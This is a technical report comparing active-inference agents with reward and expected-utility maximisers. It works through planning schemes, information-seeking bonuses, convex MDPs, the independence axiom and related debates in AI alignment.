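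They also tested an agent that looked only one step ahead but learned which states were worth reaching. In principle, this can work if preferences reflect the long-run value of each state instead of its immediate reward, because a one-step choice then takes the whole future into account. Those long-run values still have to be computed, however. The agent improved with experience but did not match the one that planned 80 steps ahead.

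Paul and colleagues did not run the standard scheme or the full recursive search, which would have required far too much computation, so neither set of simulations compares open-loop and closed-loop planning at the same horizon. Da Costa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the recursive scheme will "vastly outperform" the standard one in most reward-maximising tasks. The theorems do not establish this, although they show that only the recursive scheme has a general guarantee. How much reward the standard scheme loses depends on how often chance or new observations give the agent a reason to change its plan.

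## Are active-inference agents reward or utility maximisers?

The theorems show when an active-inference agent's actions maximise reward. They do not settle what the agent is doing the rest of the time, and the word "maximiser" is itself ambiguous. Someone who applies it to an active-inference agent could mean that

- the agent maximises R, the reward that its designer turned into preferences;
- the agent maximises some reward, which need not be R;
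- the agent maximises expected utility over outcomes, in the sense that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944.

The guarantees in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* concern R and hold only under the conditions already described. With milder preferences, even the recursive agent may give up some R for a wider spread of outcomes. So active-inference agents maximise R in a special case, but not in general.

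### A reward that depends on the odds

In an MDP, such an agent still maximises a reward, though a different one. The previous section wrote the recursive scheme as a Bellman equation with a bonus for uncertain outcomes. Counting the bonus as part of the reward, and multiplying by β, gives

r(s, a) = β × expected R(s′) + entropy of s′.

The transition probabilities fix the entropy of the next state for each state and action, so r(s, a) is a fixed number, as an ordinary reward must be. The recursive agent is therefore Bellman-optimal for r at every positive β, without taking a limit.

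The first example in this report had three actions, which reached state A with probabilities 1, 0.8 and 0.5. With β = ln 4, their r values are 1.386, 1.609 and 1.386, so an agent that chooses the 0.8 action over the certain one is maximising r exactly.

Unlike R, this reward changes when the environment does. Suppose a wet floor makes a robot slip left or right at random. Crossing the floor earns the robot a bonus of up to 0.693. Drying the floor removes that bonus, even though no state has become better or worse. An observer who inferred r from the robot's behaviour on the wet floor would mispredict its behaviour on the dry one.

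It also matters that r has a definite formula, because every deterministic state-action policy maximises some reward. One such reward is 1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. In this sense, the standard scheme maximises a reward even when it chooses the wrong action.

### Information as an added reward

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, prove a similar result for some problems with hidden states. In the simplest of these, the hidden state never changes. The agent can pay for observations as often as it likes, and then makes one final choice whose reward depends on the hidden state. Cooper and Velasquez use the rewards directly instead of encoding them as preferences, and score an observation by

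G = cost − expected information gain + expected lowest G afterwards.

Reversing the signs gives the Bellman equation for an agent that receives the ordinary reward plus one unit for every nat of information it expects to gain. A POMDP with this kind of added reward, which depends on the agent's beliefs, is called a ρ-POMDP. The result also covers problems in which the agent moves between observations, provided that neither moving nor observing changes the hidden state. For example, it would cover a CT scan but not a biopsy, which removes some of the tissue being studied.

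In the simple case the information gains add up to the agent's initial uncertainty minus its final uncertainty. The agent therefore behaves as though, besides earning the reward, it were paid for how much it knows at the end. This payment cannot exceed the entropy of its initial beliefs. If it plans over the whole episode, its expected reward is at most that amount below the best possible, or 0.693 when there are two equally likely states. (This bound is not in the paper, but it follows from the recursion.)

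Cooper and Velasquez compared this agent with one that planned on reward alone over the same number of steps. The first four tasks below had 5,000 episodes each and the last had 2,500:

| Task | Success, reward only | Success, with information | Reward, reward only | Reward, with information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: two options, one way to observe | 99.5% | 99.5% | 5.15 | 5.23 |
| Diagnosis: four conditions, two tests | 89.2% | 97.1% | −2.37 | −1.50 |
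| Bandit: find the best of four arms | 69.6% | 87.3% | 5.65 | 6.27 |
| Testbed: two options, small stakes | 90.5% | 97.1% | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Inspection: faults in eight components | 73.0% | 87.9% | −17.85 | −20.60 |

An agent that planned far enough ahead on reward alone would earn the highest possible expected reward, so the gains in Diagnosis and Bandit must come from making up for short planning horizons of three and two steps, respectively. In the testbed, the agent that valued information made 5.55 observations per episode, compared with 3.22 for the one that didn't, and was right more often but earned less. In the inspection task, its diagnoses were also more accurate, but it again earned less.

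Cooper and Velasquez argue that active inference removes the need to tune β, the weight on information, because the theory fixes it at 1. But the effect of that weight depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward and cost by ten cuts the relative weight of information to a tenth, so choosing the scale of the rewards takes the place of choosing β.

They attribute the over-exploration in the testbed to its symmetric rewards of +1 and −1. The scale of the rewards probably matters too. In the testbed, a first observation carries a penalty of 0.1 and yields 0.131 nats of information, so the gain outweighs the penalty even if the agent has no use for the answer. In Tiger, where the rewards are +10 and −100, an observation carries a penalty of 1 and yields only 0.270 nats.

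To explain when a weight of 1 works well, they calculate the lowest weight at which an agent planning one step ahead observes before choosing. When mistakes are heavily penalised, this threshold is negative, and they conclude that 1 is close to the best weight. But a negative threshold means that even an agent that places no value on information would observe. (For the testbed they report a threshold of +0.60, but their formula gives about −3.1.) In their own check on 100 randomly generated two-state problems, a weight of 1 came close to the highest reward in only 9% of them with one step of planning, and in 32% with three.

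### A version with no fixed reward

The derivation of r depends on which sources of randomness the entropy term includes. The recursion uses the entropy of the next state given the current state and action, which includes only randomness in the environment. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) instead uses the entropy of the overall distribution over states that a policy produces at each time, which also includes variation from the agent's own random choices.

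Suppose one action always leads to A, with reward 1, and another always leads to B, with reward 0. Let β = ln 4, so that the preferred probabilities of A and B are 0.8 and 0.2. The recursive agent always goes to A, because neither action has an uncertain outcome. An agent of the kind Milosevic and colleagues describe goes to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2, exactly matching the preferred probabilities.

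This agent's best policy is that 80:20 mixture, but no ordinary reward on states and actions makes it the only optimal policy. If one action has a higher value than the other, a reward maximiser should always take it, and if the two have equal values, every mixture is equally good.

Milosevic and colleagues classify the problem as a convex MDP, in which the agent minimises a convex function of how often its policy visits each state and takes each action. An ordinary expected reward is linear in these frequencies. They point out that a convex MDP has no global value function. A state has no fixed value, because how good it is to enter depends on how likely the policy is to enter it.

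A reward does exist for small changes to the current policy. Apart from a constant, it is the state's log preference minus the log probability that the current policy visits that state. The subtracted term gives a bonus to rarely visited states. This bonus changes with the policy, so the algorithm recalculates it after every update. The remaining error in G shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of updates. In a 5 × 5 grid, the resulting plan spread over the whole grid, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent took the direct path to the goal.

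Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, show that expanding the description of the state often recovers a Bellman equation. That works here if the "state" is the entire probability distribution over states. A value function then exists, but it assigns values to distributions rather than to individual states.

The two versions agree in the limit, since the probability of going to A in the example approaches 1 as β grows.

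### Expected utility over outcomes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory concerns choices between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. An agent maximises expected utility if one can assign a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average. This is possible exactly when its preferences satisfy a few axioms, and the one that matters here is independence:

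For any lotteries L, M and N and any probability p above 0, the agent prefers L to M if and only if it prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N".

N is the same on both sides, so it should not affect the choice. An agent that is indifferent between L and M is therefore also indifferent between either of them and a coin toss that decides which it gets.

An active-inference agent violates this. Suppose states A and B have the same reward R, and the agent can choose A for certain, B for certain or a fair coin toss between them. The quantity it maximises is βR for A, βR for B and βR + ln 2 for the toss, so the agent is indifferent between A and B but strictly prefers the toss to both. No utilities for A and B can produce this pattern, because they would have to be equal, and the toss's expected utility, which is their average, would then equal them too.

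The agent would give up as much as (ln 2)/β of expected reward for the toss, or about 0.07 when β = 10. As β grows, this amount approaches zero, but the agent still prefers the toss when rewards are equal, which is the tie-break in Lemma 14. All three options earn the same reward, so the agent can satisfy the optimality theorem and still violate independence.

An agent with preferences C_β is not risk-averse in the economists' sense, although active inference is commonly described as risk-averse. Economists call an agent risk-averse if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected amount. Given a choice between a sure reward of 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or 0, an agent with preferences C_β takes the gamble, again because of the extra ln 2. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, call the agent risk-averse because it avoids outcomes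 that it strongly disfavours. It does avoid them, but under C_β these are the outcomes with very low rewards, which a reward maximiser avoids too.

A defender of expected utility can reply that the example describes the outcomes too coarsely, because "A, after a coin toss" may be a different outcome from "A, for certain". If the utility of reaching s′ is βR(s′) − ln P(s′ | s, a), the toss has an expected utility of βR + ln 2 and each sure option has βR, which matches the agent's ranking.

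The calculation is correct, but describing outcomes this way leaves expected utility theory with almost no content. For any ranking of lotteries, we can give each lottery a number that reflects its rank and use that number as the utility of every outcome of the lottery. The lottery's expected utility is then that number, so any ranking can be represented as a ranking by expected utility. The independence axiom no longer rules anything out, because mixing two lotteries changes the odds and therefore replaces all the outcomes with new ones. The formula with −ln P still gives definite predictions, such as the price of the coin toss, but those come from active inference and not from the axioms.

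The choice of states causes a related problem. Suppose A has reward 1, B has reward 0.9 and β = 5. The agent prefers A, by 5 to 4.5. Now suppose B contains a lamp that is on half the time, and the modeller splits B into "B, lamp on" and "B, lamp off", both with reward 0.9. Going to B now scores 4.5 + ln 2 ≈ 5.193, so the agent prefers B. The rewards have not changed, so a reward maximiser would still go to A.

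The modeller can prevent this by halving the preference weight of each copy of B, which exactly cancels the extra entropy. But that requires deciding which differences between states matter, and the exponential formula for C_β does not specify this.

### Interchangeable formulas, different philosophies

In an appendix, *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* notes that log preferences can be read as reward functions and vice versa, which makes it possible to relate the behaviour of active-inference and reinforcement-learning agents. But it also describes the two frameworks as profoundly different in philosophy. Reinforcement learning starts from the principle that an agent should maximise reward, while active inference describes systems that maintain their structure over time.

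Rosas and colleagues use the fact that, if preferred probabilities are proportional to exp(reward), maximising expected reward is the same as minimising the cross-entropy between predictions and preferences, which this report has called expected surprise. Active inference minimises expected surprise minus entropy. Converting rewards into log preferences therefore preserves a reward maximiser's whole objective, and active inference adds an entropy term to it. Similarly, a diagram in the paper on reward maximisation shows expected utility as what remains of expected free energy after other terms are removed.

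The same authors ask whether reward maximisation is the right account of intelligent behaviour. They cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open as well as pursuing reward. They also concede that exploring during a reward task can be consistent with reward maximisation, since information usually leads to more reward later. This evidence would favour active inference only if people gave up more reward for information or variety than its later usefulness could justify.

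*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* looks for a general account of agency beyond reward. It starts from a probabilistic description of an agent and its environment, and assumes that the agent responds deterministically to its surroundings when described in enough detail. From this it derives an expected free energy that is lower for more probable courses of action. The paper concludes that any reinforcement-learning agent that meets its assumptions behaves like an active-inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences.

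This universality has a drawback similar to that of redescribing outcomes. In the derivation, the agent's "preferences" are the probabilities of what will happen to it, given its history. A gambler who reliably loses would therefore count as preferring to lose. That may be a useful way to describe behaviour, but it cannot show that the agent wants what it gets, or that reward maximisation is the wrong theory of the agent's behaviour.

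### The contrast in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have also drawn this contrast. In 2025, Richard Ngo discussed expected utility maximisation and active inference as rival theories of agency. One apparent difference is that active inference represents goals as probabilities, whereas expected utility theory keeps beliefs and desires separate.

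That difference is smaller than it looks. Rosas and colleagues draw on LessWrong essays by John Wentworth and Abram Demski. Wentworth equates maximising utility with minimising description length, which is the cross-entropy identity above. Demski describes a way to shift value into probability without changing any choice. For example, an agent that gives a prize a probability of 1/2 and a value of 1 can make the same choices as one that gives it a probability of 2/3 and a value of 1/2, if the same transformation applies to all their options. We therefore can't tell from choices alone whether an agent stores its goals as utilities or as probabilities, though we can tell whether it gives something up for a coin toss between equally good outcomes.

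Steven Byrnes and a critic have argued on the forum over whether the free energy principle, the broader theory behind active inference, explains anything. The answer depends on how much the theorist fixes in advance. Almost any behaviour will fit if preferences can be chosen to match it, but fixing the reward, β and the set of states rules some behaviour out. For example, an agent following the recursive scheme at β = 10 would give up 0.05 of reward for the coin toss, so an agent that refused would not fit the scheme.
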